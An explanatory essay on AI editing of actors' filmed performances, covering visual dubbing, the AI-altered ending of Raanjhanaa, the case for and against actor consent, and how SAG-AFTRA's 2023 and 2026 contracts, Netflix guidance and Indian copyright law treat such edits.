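The clearest evidence of growth in AI editing comes from dubbing and old films. When Amazon began AI-aided dubbing, it chose 12 films and series that would not otherwise have been dubbed. This changed only the sound, but the same reasoning applies to editing lip movements. *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard, describes how the Indian company Eros re-released the 2013 film *Raanjhanaa* with a new ending made with AI, in which the hero opens his eyes instead of dying. The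 lead actor, Dhanush, objected publicly, but the cinema chain PVR Inox sold 35% of the available tickets to the Tamil version in the month of its re-release, compared with an average of 23% in 2025. Some of the audience may have come because of the controversy. Eros is now looking through its catalog of 3,000 titles for more films to alter. Nobody would have reshot these films, so the edits don't replace earlier work.

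### Why the true extent is unknown

The films named above are almost certainly a small part of the total. Flawless says on its website that every major studio and streaming company trusts its visual dubbing, and shows the logos of Disney, Warner Bros., Netflix, Sony and others. But Flawless' *Case Studies* covers only three feature films: *Fall*, *Watch the Skies* and *Playdate*. Only *Playdate* belongs to a company whose logo appears on the website. TNW names one more film, Sony's *Venom: The Last Dance* (2024), and adds that some clients don't want to talk about their results. A logo could represent a whole dubbed film, a single line or an unused test.

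NeuralGarage's press release lists eleven Indian production companies as customers, but none of them made either of the two films it describes. It mentions "dialogue correction" without naming a film that used it. Yash Raj Films, which made *War 2*, didn't answer questions from Reuters.

Studios and actors have reasons to keep these edits quiet. Before *Fall* opened, Lionsgate feared a backlash and was prepared to pull the release unless Flawless settled the matter with the actors' union. A rating edit can be a good story to tell afterwards, but an actor gains nothing if the public learns that somebody removed their wrinkles or improved their crying, and a director may not want to admit that a praised performance needed help. Such work is often confidential for this reason, and some of it now leaves little record outside the cutting room. Beauty Box runs on the editor's own computer, so there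 may be no outside effects company to credit or ask about the work.

Some of the reporting on even the best-known case is second-hand. PetaPixel and The A.V. Club's *Lionsgate used deepfake tech to remove f-bombs for PG-13 rating* both rely on Variety for much of their information, but they credit the same remark to different actors. PetaPixel credits Currey with the remark, which is about the speaker's own mouth movements, while The A.V. Club credits her co-star, Virginia Gardner.

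Viewers can't tell from the picture alone whether software has altered an actor's mouth. *The Internet Can’t Stop Talking About People’s Mouths* (Rawden, 2026) reported that viewers kept commenting on the characters' mouths in Netflix's *The Christmas Switch* in November 2026. Software might have altered the lips badly, but ordinary dubbing can also make a mouth look wrong.

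## If editing has always reshaped acting, why should the actor have to agree?

Effects artists seldom show the public what they have changed on an actor's face, but in early 2007 Jeff Okun, who supervised the effects on *Blood Diamond* (2006), showed a Visual Effects Society conference two versions of a shot of Jennifer Connelly. Near the end of the film, her character hears tragic news on her cell phone, and a single tear rolls down her cheek. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Connelly's face was clear in the original and that the tear was added digitally after the shoot. Okun had told Below the Line, a film-industry website, that "if anyone sees any of the visual effects, then we've failed the movie".

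An unnamed technician complained to the London *Times* that such a change produces "a dishonest moment". The Washington Times imagined that Connelly "wasn't too happy" either, but it didn't quote her or report whether anyone had asked her first. Her case is good evidence of what film-makers do, but not of what actors think about it.

Keanu Reeves objected to a tear that film-makers added to his face in the early 2000s or perhaps the 1990s. "It was like, I don't even have to be here," he told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *Keanu Reeves has a lot to say on AI, deepfakes, VFX*. Years ago he had a clause put into his contracts that forbids digital changes to his performances without his permission. He won't name the film, according to The Independent's *Keanu Reeves reveals unusual CGI clause in his contracts*, so nobody can check how the tear affected the scene.

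Reeves doesn't mind having a blink removed, and he accepts ordinary cutting because "you know you're going to be edited, but you're participating in that". Many filmmakers would ask why adding a tear is any different.

### The case for free alteration

Editors have always changed performances. Vsevolod Pudovkin, a student of the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov, described an experiment from around 1920 in which Kuleshov joined the same blank close-up of an actor to pictures of a bowl of soup, a coffin and a child at play. Viewers praised how subtly the actor's feelings changed. The editing had made them see feelings he hadn't played, without altering his face.

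The choice of takes adds to this freedom. If a scene has ten shots and the actor gave five usable takes of each, the editor can assemble it in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways, even before deciding where to cut. The actor would probably dislike many of them. In a 2007 Slashdot post, *Don't Believe What You See at the Movies*, MattSparkes quotes the London *Times* on effects artists who splice together takes of a failed love scene so that both actors seem to be enjoying themselves.

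Other people often supply part of a performance. *The digital resurrection of Margaret Thatcher* (Lees, Bashford-Rogers and Keppel-Palmer, 2021) cites the film scholar James Naremore's observation that several people typically play one film role, counting stunt performers, body doubles and voice actors. The paper adds the editor, the sound editor and the colorist, who adjusts the picture's colors. In an article from the Directors Guild of America (2003), the director John Stockwell describes putting his lead actress's face on a real surfer's body to show her riding a huge wave. He thought it helped that she was little known, because audiences could believe he had found an actress who surfed that well.

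Dubbing replaces an actor's voice. According to Lyman (2021), in *Can A.I. help Hollywood dub The Rock into another language?*, it became an art form in Italy after the Second World War, and many English-speaking actors have paid tribute to the Italian dubbers. Li argues that dubbing and subtitles both disrupt a viewer's immersion. If so, altering the lips might serve the original performance better than leaving them alone, and might also bring the actor a bigger audience. Maxime Cottray of XYZ Films, which distributed *Watch the Skies*, says in the BBC's *Will AI make language dubbing easy for film and TV?* that foreign-language films in America have mostly reached only art-house audiences on the coast.

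Effects artists also point out that a feature film is fiction. Jeff Heusser, a co-founder of fxguide, asked The Washington Times whether a digital tear was any less honest than eye drops before a take or a box to make an actor look taller. Thomas Nittmann of the retouching company Lola said his colleagues had "turned frowns into smiles" and corrected dialogue. He saw no moral problem, because they work under the film-makers' direction and mostly make actors look better.

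One actor's refusal also affects everyone else. Suppose a visual dub needs the agreement of 20 speaking actors, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing, whatever the others decide. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Otherwise, the producer has to drop the edit or leave some mouths out of sync, even though most of the cast wanted it. The investors also lose money if the film fails, whereas an actor on a fixed fee gets paid anyway.

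Finally, the producer usually owns the footage and can cut an actor out of the film completely without asking. It seems odd that the producer should then need permission to add a tear to the actor's face.

### Did the actor do it?

The obvious reply is that editors select from what the actor did. If the actor never cried on set, none of the 9,765,625 versions contains a tear. An actor who thinks the character would hold back can protect that choice by not crying in any take, but that fails if an effects artist can add the tear later. By the same reasoning, cutting an actor from a film differs from altering their performance, because the actor may lose a great deal but isn't credited with acting they didn't do.

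It can't be the whole answer, because doubles also make actors appear to do things they never did. Stockwell's actress didn't ride the wave, but it would be strange to say that he wronged her by suggesting she had. The actors in the love scene never enjoyed it together, although every look in it may be their own.

It makes more sense to ask whether the edit overrides an acting choice. Heusser defended digital effects by pointing to Gary Sinise, who received an Oscar nomination for *Forrest Gump* after effects artists had made him appear to have no legs. That effect changed Sinise's body but not the emotion he showed on his face. The tear is different because it changes how Connelly's character takes the news. It overrode Connelly's choice if she had decided to play a woman controlling herself, but it matched her intention if she had tried to cry and failed.

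Heusser's point about eye drops answers the technician well, since both tears are fake and deceive the audience equally. It is a poor answer to Reeves, because an actor knows about the drops before the take, can play the scene accordingly and can argue with the director about whether the character should cry at all.

Reeves's exception for blinks is harder to defend as a general rule, because removing them also changes the acting. The list in the London *Times* includes removing blinks from a lingering gaze, presumably to make it more intense. A director could argue that one tear is too small to matter, just as Reeves may think a missing blink is.

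The argument from dubbing also has a weakness. *Ghosts in the Celluloid* (Holliday, 2023) compares TrueSync, Flawless's dubbing software, with the multiple-language versions of early sound cinema. Studios shot a film in several languages at once, reusing the sets and costumes and sometimes the stars, so producers have wanted this product for about a century. But a star who appeared in three versions had to act three times, while TrueSync needs only one filmed performance.

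Ordinary dubbing doesn't change the actor's face, so the mismatch between lips and voice reminds viewers that somebody else is speaking. Visual dubbing removes that reminder. Flawless tells customers in *Perfect Sync For Every Dub* that they can record either the original actors or voice actors, so an actor may appear to speak with a stranger's voice and phrasing. In *Face to interface*, Holliday (2023) expects people to discuss TrueSync in terms of "loss and gain". He sees more flexible multilingual film-making as the gain, but also describes anxiety that performers' bodies are becoming disposable.

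### Whose performance is it?

An actor may still have a special claim to a performance that many people make. Lees and colleagues write that the other contributions do not negate the actor's "primary role". Dominic Lees also knows the director's side of the argument, having directed forty episodes of television drama, according to ZHdK's *Dominic Lees*.

Their own project is a difficult case because a viewer who admired the performance would find it hard to say whom to praise. They filmed the actress Ros Adler as Margaret Thatcher and replaced her face with Thatcher's. Adler supplied the movements and expressions, a historical picture supplied the features, and the software warped one to fit the other. The director gave up close-ups because the software couldn't handle a face that large in the frame, so the computer scientist advising on set also influenced the performance.

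If an actor and a director made a performance together, neither has an obvious right to remake it alone. But somebody has to make the final decision, and on most films that is the director or the producer. Actors accept this for cuts, though Reeves wants an exception for digital changes. Chad Stahelski, who directed him in *John Wick: Chapter 4*, sounds sympathetic. According to The A.V. Club, he said in the same interview that "you can't beat the blood, sweat, and tears of real people".

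### Reputation and later work

Actors get parts partly because of how they looked in earlier ones, so they could lose work because of a bad edit. There is little evidence that this has happened. In 2007 The Washington Times reported that no actor had complained to the Screen Actors Guild, SAG-AFTRA's predecessor, about an alteration. Actors can't complain about edits they haven't noticed, but if Nittmann is right that most changes are flattering, many may have had no reason to complain. The newspaper called Connelly's scene moving.

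Flattering edits can still harm other actors. Suppose a casting director watches 100 convincing crying scenes, 25 of which are convincing only because of effects artists. If the director can't tell which ones were edited, each scene has only a 75% chance of showing what the actor can do. The 75 actors who did their own crying lose some of the credit. Asking for consent wouldn't help them, because the other 25 would probably be glad to give it. Protecting actors' reputations is therefore a good reason to require consent for damaging edits, which some countries' moral rights also cover. For flattering edits, it supports disclosure more than it supports a consent requirement.

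### What an early signature can cover

An actor who signs a contract before filming can't know which changes the director will want a year later. Producers can point out that the actor doesn't know how the film will be cut either, but the actor does know that the cut can contain only what the camera recorded. A general permission for digital changes has no such limit, and it covers more as the software improves. An actor who signed one in 1998 could hardly have foreseen a neural network that would re-age the face in any old shot in seconds per frame.

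Some actors have welcomed digital changes within limits. *The Digital Face and Deepfakes on Screen* (Bode, Lees and Golding, 2021) reports that in 1994 Tom Cruise didn't want to restrict the creative uses of digital technology, but he said, "I don't want anybody else playing the roles I play." James Earl Jones let a digital version of his voice go on playing Darth Vader even after his death. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, gives this example in *La IA divide a Hollywood* (Montañez Romero, 2026) and says such uses require informed consent, control over the use and fair pay.

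Bruce Willis allowed a company to put his face in a Russian advertisement. His spokesperson denied later press reports that he had sold the company the rights to his appearance, according to Lewis Silkin's *Deepfakes are coming even if the Bruce Willis rumours die hard* (2022). Jones and Willis both agreed to a particular use that they could picture in advance, though neither use altered an existing film performance. On *Here*, Tom Hanks and Robin Wright even had the live preview. These cases are evidence that performers will accept quite drastic changes if asked, but not that asking is unnecessary.

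### When an actor can't afford to refuse

Reeves could get his clause because studios wanted him. In 1998 the Screen Actors Guild tried to get similar protection for everyone, as The Washington Times reports, but the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, rejected the proposal, so actors had to negotiate individually. Union contracts now require consent for some digital changes, with exceptions.

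Elsewhere, actors can face strong pressure to sign. In July 2023, Lees wrote in The Conversation's *Actors are really worried about the use of AI by movie studios* that actors feel obliged to give up their rights "in all media" and "in perpetuity". Mathilde Pavis, an expert on AI and intellectual property, told him that producers were adding AI uses to contracts without offering anything more in return. That month, Crabtree-Ireland accused the studios of wanting to scan extras for one day's pay and use the scans forever without consent. The AMPTP's account conflicts with his, as it said its proposal required consent for both replicas and alterations.

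Many performers have no written contract to negotiate. The IPKat's *Deepfake technology and the law* cites a Japanese survey in which 93.8% of performers feared that AI would violate their rights, and another in which only 2.6% of music and internet-video performers had written contracts. People who fear AI may be more likely to answer the first survey, but low bargaining power would be a problem even if the true figures were much less extreme.

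If an actor can't realistically refuse, a rule that only requires a signature won't change much. The timing of the request matters more. Before filming, the producer can give the part to someone else, so an unknown actor will probably get nothing for agreeing to future edits. After filming, the producer needs that particular actor's consent. In the ten-shot example from the comparison of reshoots and edits, editing cost $27,000 less than reshooting. An actor whose contract requires them to return for reshoots could ask for almost that much before reshooting became cheaper.

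The actor and the producer will disagree about whether that is fair bargaining power or a hold-up by someone who has already been paid. A union can avoid this dispute by agreeing on a standard fee in advance, and the British union Equity has campaigned for collective agreements with informed consent and time limits on the use of a performer's likeness. But a standard fee doesn't help an actor who objects to the edit itself.

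### Where the two sides differ

Actors and producers disagree about changes to a role the actor agreed to play. Hardly any actors want a veto over ordinary cutting, and few producers openly defend putting an actor into a new role without asking.

If a tear suits the scene, the director could have asked for it on set, and most actors would have tried to provide it. A supporter of free alteration concludes that adding it later only completes what the actor was hired to do. Reeves would answer that on set he could have said no or suggested something better. The director can still ask him afterward with a phone call, so the dispute is over whether the director may make the edit if Reeves refuses.

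People divide differently over the woman who smiles slightly when she hears about her partner's arrest. If the editor takes the smile from another of the actress's own takes, people who object only to invented acting have to allow it, even though it can make her innocent character look guilty. People who think an actor should know what kind of person she is playing have to object, but then Kuleshov's method is also a problem for them, because an editor might create the same suspicion by cutting to the police.

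An edit made to get a lower rating sets one actor's wishes against the interests of the rest of the production. Suppose the star refuses to let software change a swear word to "freaking" because the character would never say that, and the distributor won't release the film without a PG-13. The producer can still mute the word or cut away, so the refusal may only make the scene clumsier. A supporter of consent can accept a clumsier scene, because nobody has made the actor say something they rejected. The other actors may disagree, because their film now looks worse.

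The hardest case is an improvement the actor never discovers. An effects artist strengthens some weak crying, critics praise the performance, and the actor gets better parts as a result. If consent exists only to protect actors from harm, this actor has no complaint. But Reeves's stated complaint about the tear was that it made him feel he didn't have to be there, not that it made him look bad.

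## When must a Hollywood producer ask the actor?

Keanu Reeves had to negotiate his own veto over digital changes to his performances. Since the 2023 actors' strike, SAG-AFTRA's contract with the studios has given a weaker version of this right to actors in the films and scripted series it covers. The rules are in the *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (SAG-AFTRA, 2023) and apply to actors hired from about March 2024.

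Under the memorandum, a producer needs an actor's consent to digitally alter a performance the actor has already recorded. This applies whether an artist paints in a tear by hand or a neural network generates it. But the producer doesn't need consent if the picture or sound stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or if the change serves a listed exempt purpose.

Because the rule says "and/or", a producer can argue that an altered shot is acceptable if it matches the script, even if the actor performed it differently, or if it matches another take that departs from the script. Scott Mann of Flawless seems to read the rule this way when he says the union treats changes made from already recorded material as agreed in advance.

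### What the actor has to sign

The consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of the alteration, and the actor must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *FAQs on AI* that a paragraph in bold type isn't enough without that signature. Some members feared that "reasonably" would let producers write vague descriptions, but the union replied that an arbitrator would still insist on a specific one.

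Of three invented clauses, "The producer may add tears in scene 42" would probably pass, and "The producer may alter the performance digitally" would almost certainly fail. The third, "The producer may strengthen or soften the performer's emotions in any scene", is harder to judge because it specifies the kind of change but not the scene or the amount.

An actor can sign such a clause when taking the job, before filming the scene. The union concedes in the same FAQs that a producer may refuse to hire somebody who won't agree to a scan, and the alteration rule doesn't stop a producer from also turning away an actor who won't accept a clause about tears. The rule therefore does more to inform unknown actors before they sign than to help them refuse.

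Consent stays valid after the actor's death unless the actor limited it. If the actor died without giving consent, the producer has to ask whoever controls the actor's rights, usually the estate. If nobody can find that person, the producer has to ask the union.

### The exceptions

Producers don't need consent for changes they make after filming for these purposes:

- cosmetics, wardrobe, clarity, noise reduction, and adding visual effects, sound effects or filters
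- timing, speed and continuity
- pitch or tone
- age ratings and broadcasters' content standards
- "an adjustment in dialogue or narration"
- dubbing or the use of a double, where the contract already permits them
- fitting the actor's lips, face, body or voice to a foreign language
- changes necessary for sale to a particular market, such as cutting talk of a plane crash from the version for airlines
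- "other similar purposes"

A footnote limits the ratings exception to changes that get the film a rating for a wider audience, so a producer can use it to soften a swear word but not to add one. The exception for content standards likewise covers only stricter standards.

Some of the exempt changes are not minor, although SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, *Digital Replicas 101*, describes them that way and presents the exceptions as room for producers to "fix it in post". The language exception can cover every line an actor speaks in a film, and the memorandum sets no limit on how far an "adjustment in dialogue" may go. Changing "I'll call you tomorrow" to "I'll call you tonight" is clearly an adjustment. A producer could use the same exception to defend changing "I didn't kill him" to "I did kill him", though an arbitrator might well disagree.

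The exception for particular markets may be just as wide. Its two examples concern dialogue, but it also covers changes to "photography". If a film made under this contract received a face swap like the one in the Chinese version of *Together*, the producer could argue that the sale depended on it. The actor could answer that removing his face is more than an adjustment for local taste. The memorandum doesn't settle who is right.

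When members asked why dubbing was exempt, SAG-AFTRA answered that its contracts already permitted dubbing and that the exception followed current practice. That answer is fair for voices, but ordinary dubbing doesn't change the filmed face, so the permission to alter lips and facial movements gave producers more than they already had.

### Alterations and replicas

A separate part of the agreement covers digital replicas, which let a producer show an actor in material the actor never performed. Adding a tear to an actress's filmed face is an alteration, while adding her to a dinner scene she never filmed is the use of a replica. The law firm Perkins Coie makes the same distinction in its guide *Generative AI in Movies and TV* (2024).

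A producer might use the same software to create a replica as to alter a recorded performance. If the producer uses a replica to alter a recorded performance, the memorandum's alteration rule applies. The replica rules don't cover some familiar effects, including digital doubles for dangerous stunts and scenes in which nobody could recognize the actor, for instance behind a mask.

Producers have more duties with replicas. They must give the actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or tell the actor on hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away, and the session counts as work. To use the replica in a different film, they must get new consent and negotiate a new fee. They can't get that consent when they first hire the actor, except for a planned set of films such as a trilogy. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that the employer owns the replica, so the actor's control comes from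 the right to refuse a use.

Pay is the biggest difference. The alteration rule sets no fee for a principal actor (one with a speaking part), although an actor whose consent the producer needs can ask for money. A replica that does an actor's work in the same film earns

payment = estimated production days × daily rate

The daily rate is the actor's own or the union minimum, whichever is higher.

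For example, an actor is hired for one day on a low-budget film at $1,000. The minimum for such films has been $834 a day since July 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026). The producer then uses a replica of him in two more scenes. The rest of the cast spent one day filming the first and two days filming the second, so he would have worked three more days and gets 3 × $1,000 = $3,000. This payment counts as wages, so the producer also owes the pension and health plans 22% of it, or $660, at the rate in force since September 2026. The actor may also earn residuals, which are payments actors receive when a film is later released in other markets.

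The producer makes the estimate and must do so in good faith, using objective criteria. The estimate excludes overtime and idle days between scenes. If the producer decides that the actor would have finished his part of the longer scene in one day, the actor gets only $2,000. The actor could challenge that decision, but the dispute would be about work he never did.

Actors don't always get extra pay when a producer uses their replica. An actor hired for a five-day week who worked three days gets nothing more for a replica that does two more days' work, because the weekly fee would have covered those days. An actor who played the scene in person isn't paid again for a replica in it either. The memorandum gives the example of digitally moving someone from the front seat of a car to the back. Actors employed under Schedule F, the part of the contract for well-paid film actors on a flat fee,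 also get no extra pay for a replica.

### What changed in 2026

The current agreement runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes its AI terms.

The most important change for edited performances is a narrower meaning of "scripted". Under the 2023 wording, a producer could rewrite a scene after the shoot, alter the actor's face to match the new pages and argue that the result was as scripted. Now a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day they performed the scene. If an actress plays a scene on May 3 and again on May 10, only pages she received by May 10 count.

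Producers could still use the May 9 pages to justify altering a take from May 3, when she was playing the scene differently. A reshoot would also move the deadline, since she would be performing the scene again.

The 2026 agreement also expressly extends the protections to a replica built from the film's own footage, without a scan of the actor. Earlier union guidance had left this unclear. The 2023 FAQs described replicas arising from an actor's employment as made with the actor's participation, while the 2024 bulletin said only that a producer might ask members to take part. Without the 2026 change, the protections would have become much less useful as tools such as Flawless's began to work without the actor present.

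Producers also need a business reason they can state before asking an actor to agree to a scan, though they don't have to volunteer it. They must restrict access to replicas, and they generally stay responsible for a replica after selling it unless the union approves the buyer. During a strike, they can't use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Previously, an actor's consent from before a strike stayed valid during it.

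### Does dubbing now require consent?

A producer needs the actor's consent to use a digital replica to put a performance into another language if the production starts filming on or after July 1, 2027. Films that start earlier stay under the old rule permanently, according to The Medium's *Hollywood Just Drew a Line in the Sand on AI Actors* (2026). A film that starts shooting in June 2027 could therefore get a new French version in 2040 without the actor's consent.

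It is less clear whether the new rule covers visual dubbing. The 2023 language exception applied to both replicas and alterations, but the Association of Talent Agents describes its reversal only for replicas. The association's summary doesn't mention the separate permission to adjust an actor's lips. If that permission remains in the full 2026 agreement, a producer could hire a French voice actor, change the filmed mouth to match and call the result an alteration rather than a replica.

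The actor could reasonably argue that software that builds a 3D model of a face from footage and then generates a new mouth has made a replica without a scan, which the 2026 terms protect. Whether that is right depends on the agreement's exact wording, and a producer who doesn't want to test it can ask the actor. Imitating the actor's own voice in French is a simpler case, because a voice alone can be a replica. Such imitation will need consent from July 2027.

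### Six edits under the rules

The table applies the 2026 terms to six edits and assumes that the 2023 exceptions otherwise still stand. The first five involve principal actors.

| Edit | Does the producer need consent? | Extra pay set by the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softening an expletive for a lower rating | No | None |
| Adding a tear | No if the script called for it, otherwise doubtful | None |
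| Adding a smile that implies guilt | Probably, but doubtful if the smile comes from another take | None |
| De-ageing | No if the script called for it, otherwise doubtful | None |
| Fitting the mouth to French | No if filming starts before July 2027, doubtful after that | None |
| Making a background actor speak | Probably | Upgrade to a day performer's rate |

Replacing an expletive with a milder word is the easiest case because the ratings exception covers exactly that change. The producer doesn't have to ask, even if the actor strongly objects to the new word.

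Whether the producer must ask before adding the tear depends largely on the script. If the script included "she weeps" and the actress stayed dry-eyed, the producer can argue that the tear brings the shot closer to the script. This is an odd result, since an actress who ignored the direction on purpose made the kind of choice that Reeves wants to protect.

If the script didn't mention crying, the producer could argue that a single added tear leaves the performance substantially as she played it, or that a tear is simply a visual effect. Every digital alteration is a visual effect in some sense, so accepting the second argument would mean producers hardly ever needed consent. An arbitrator might reasonably limit the visual effects exception to things like rain or blood. The actress has the better case if she held back her tears deliberately, but she could still lose.

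If software generates the smile of the woman who hears that her business partner has been arrested, none of the exceptions fits well, because the smile has nothing to do with dialogue, ratings or cosmetics and it changes what the character seems to know. The new meaning of "scripted" also helps the actor, because a producer who decides after the shoot that the character was guilty all along can't rely on a script the actor never saw.

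Her position is weaker if the editor uses a smile from another take, because the producer can say that she recorded it. She would have to argue that the rule protects her performance of the scene as a whole, including when she smiled and at what. Moving her own smile by one second might even count as a change of timing.

De-ageing often counts as scripted, because an actor who accepts a part that runs from age 25 to 60 will usually have read about the age range before filming. Removing the eye bags of an actor who plays his own age is cosmetic. But if the director decides during editing to turn a present-day scene into a flashback and makes the actor look 20 years younger, the change was not in the script, and calling it cosmetic is a stretch. If a younger double plays the scene with the actor's face added, the replica rules apply instead, which require the actor's consent and usually daily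 pay.

Of the six actors, only the background actor is guaranteed more pay. If a producer alters a background actor's lips or face so that they seem to speak, and includes dialogue, they become a day performer and earn $834 instead of $231 at the low-budget rates. A party guest whose altered lips move silently still earns $231. The producer probably also needs consent to add dialogue, because a background actor hasn't recorded any lines, and it is hard to call a person's first line an adjustment in dialogue.

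### The vote and the objections

AI was the main source of dissent when members voted on the 2023 contract, according to Fortune (2023). Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, called their concerns legitimate. In the 2026 contract vote, 91.42% of votes were in favor on a turnout of 19.25% (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*), so about 17.6% of eligible members voted for the deal and 1.7% against it. The result shows that few members were determined to stop the agreement, but it doesn't show what the four-fifths who didn't vote thought of it.

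Crabtree-Ireland says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that many small and medium-sized changes add up to "a fundamental improvement" in the rules on replicas and synthetic performers (AI-generated characters that aren't recognizable as any real person). He didn't make the same claim for alterations, where the main gain is the new meaning of "scripted". The studios also sounded satisfied, with the AMPTP linking the deal to the industry's long-term stability in a statement quoted by the Miami Herald (2026).

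*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some critics thought four years, rather than the usual three, was too long for a contract about AI. The studios had proposed the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA says in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that it agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. The critics have a point about edited performances. DeepEditor was still taking applications for early access about 18 months before this contract began, and the exceptions will normally stay as they are until 2030.

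The Medium objects that consent rules slow American studios down while Indian studios work without them. In Britain, Equity wants to catch up with the Americans. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* reports that the union responded to the deal by saying it would accept nothing below the global standard on AI.

### What happens if the producer doesn't ask

An actor whose producer fails to get a required consent can go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. No arbitrator's decision on an altered performance seems to have become public by December 2026, so the doubtful results in the table remain guesses. Similarly, the union thought the older contract clauses that let producers use an actor's "simulated likeness" were void, but told members in the FAQs that it had no arbitration decisions to confirm this.

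Under the 2023 memorandum, an actor who wins in arbitration can get only money, so the arbitrator can't order the studio to remove an added tear. The amount would also be hard to decide, because the contract sets no price for an alteration. For a replica, an arbitrator could start from the number of days and the daily rate. A producer with a release date a week away might go ahead without asking and pay later if necessary.

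A union can discourage this by making the penalty unpredictable. The actors' union did so for synthetic performers in 2026, and damages in those cases can exceed what a human actor would have earned. The agents' summary doesn't mention a similar change for alterations.

### Netflix's own rules

A producer may also have to satisfy the company that pays for the film. Netflix's guidance on generative AI, quoted at length in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, urges caution with changes to a performance's "emotional tone, delivery, or intent". Even subtle edits, Netflix warns, can have legal consequences or harm reputations. Its example is "visual ADR", which means altering an actor's lips or facial performance to fit new, unscripted dialogue. (ADR is the re-recording of lines after the shoot.)

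Netflix's test handles the doubtful cases better than the union's. Adding a tear changes the emotional tone, and adding a guilty smile changes the intent, even if the smile comes from another take. Replacing an expletive with a milder word can count as visual ADR if the new word wasn't in the script, although the union contract exempts that change. A producer working for Netflix might therefore have to check an edit that the union contract allows.

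Netflix mostly asks its partners to be careful and to consult the company. They need Netflix's written approval before they use generative AI on an actor's likeness or in finished material. Its guidance describes the threshold for the actor's own consent as "exceptionally high" when an edit may alter the intent or character of a performance, but doesn't define that threshold. It also tells partners to follow union requirements when they make replicas. An actor probably couldn't enforce the guidance directly, and would have to show that the edit also broke the union contract.

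The guidance also covers outside vendors, such as effects companies. The tools they use are not supposed to store a production's material or train on it.

### How software records approval

DeepEditor's watermark comes off only after the necessary approvals. Approving a shot has an advantage over signing a contract clause because the actress can see the tear on her own face and judge its size and timing, which no "reasonably specific description" could fully convey.

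The record is useful in a dispute only if it identifies the exact version she approved. An editor could show her a smile with the Interpolation control at 40, get her approval and then raise the control to 70. The contract also requires a signature, so a production should make sure pressing an approval button counts as one.

The timing of consent could also cause trouble. SAG-AFTRA tells members in its guide that producers must get their consent before altering a performance, but an editor using DeepEditor can make a draft first and ask later. An actor may find it harder to refuse once the director and the studio have seen the edit and like it, though a watermarked draft that stays in the cutting room does little harm.

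The request also has to go through the production's rights manager, who must know which changes are exempt. If the manager classifies the guilty smile as an exempt timing change, the actress may first see it at the premiere, without having been asked.

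## What can an actor do where no union contract applies?

Most actors outside Hollywood have no agreement like SAG-AFTRA's, so what they can refuse depends on their own contracts and on national law. The best-known dispute of this kind is over the AI-made ending of the Indian film *Raanjhanaa*.

### The new ending of *Raanjhanaa*

In the Hindi love story *Raanjhanaa* (2013), Dhanush plays Kundan, who dies at the end. On August 1, 2025, the producer, Eros, released a Tamil version, *Ambikapathy*, in which Kundan survives. According to Open Magazine's *Raanjhanaa’s AI re-release ignites debate over creative rights*, some fans were delighted, and one wrote, "My Kundan is alive."

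In The Week's *Dhanush expresses disapproval of AI-generated 'Raanjhanaa' climax*, Dhanush says that Eros went ahead with the new climax "despite my clear objection" and that this was "not the film I committed to 12 years ago". He also called for stricter regulation. The director, Aanand L. Rai, had written to Eros about the change and said he hadn't consented to it either. Rai advised other film-makers to be careful about what they sign.

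Eros's chief executive, Pradeep Dwivedi, replied that the company was the sole copyright holder and was entitled "both legally and ethically" to adapt the film. He added that Eros had labeled the new version clearly and that the original was still available. In The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team* (2025), Rai accepts that the film legally belongs to Eros and that the company can go on making money from it, but asks, "Why tamper?"

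Eros and Dhanush disagree about what happened before the release. Eros says its representative discussed the changes with Dhanush's team and received no formal objection. Both accounts could be true if somebody on his team objected by phone. The lack of a formal objection matters less than Eros suggests, because Indian law doesn't require an actor to object in advance. A written objection would mainly have helped Dhanush if he had asked a court to stop the release.

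No court ruling on the new ending seems to have become public by December 2026. Jain reported in *Raanjhanaa Reimagined* (August 2025) that Rai intended to take legal action, but the known cases between him and Eros are about other things. Eros is suing Rai and others for 840 million rupees, alleging that his later film *Tere Ishk Mein* copied characters from *Raanjhanaa* and traded on its name (NDTV, *Eros Sues Aanand L Rai For Rs 84 Crore*). Rai has called that lawsuit "nothing serious". Eros also complained to a company-law tribunal about how Rai's company was managed. The tribunal dismissed the complaint as "vexatious" because the two companies had agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration (Film Information, *NCLT Disposes of Eros’ Company Petition Against Aanand L. Rai’s Company*, 2026).

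In another Indian case, the Madras High Court refused in July 2026 to stop the release of an AI-enhanced version of *Kochadaiiyaan*, a film starring Rajinikanth. The ruling is little help to actors because the applicant was an advertising firm in a long-running financial dispute with the producer (Thyagarajan, 2026, *Madras High Court refuses to restrain release of AI-enhanced version*), and the court didn't have to decide what an actor could refuse.

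### What the producer owns

Under India's Copyright Act, the producer is the author of a film, and actors have a separate, weaker performer's right. Once actors agree in writing to appear in a film, they can't object to the producer's use of their performance in "the same film" unless their contract lets them.

Dhanush could argue that a version with the opposite ending isn't the same film. Eros has made this argument a little easier by describing its release as separate from the original. But *Ambikapathy* contains nearly all of the original, and a court might well treat it as a new edition of the same film.

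Rai is in a weaker position because Indian law doesn't count the director as an author of the film. In Britain, the director and the producer are joint authors, and a director can object to derogatory treatment of the film unless he has waived that right, as film contracts usually require. The writer of *Raanjhanaa*, Himanshu Sharma, may have the strongest claim as an author, since a screenplay is a work in its own right and the new ending changes his story.

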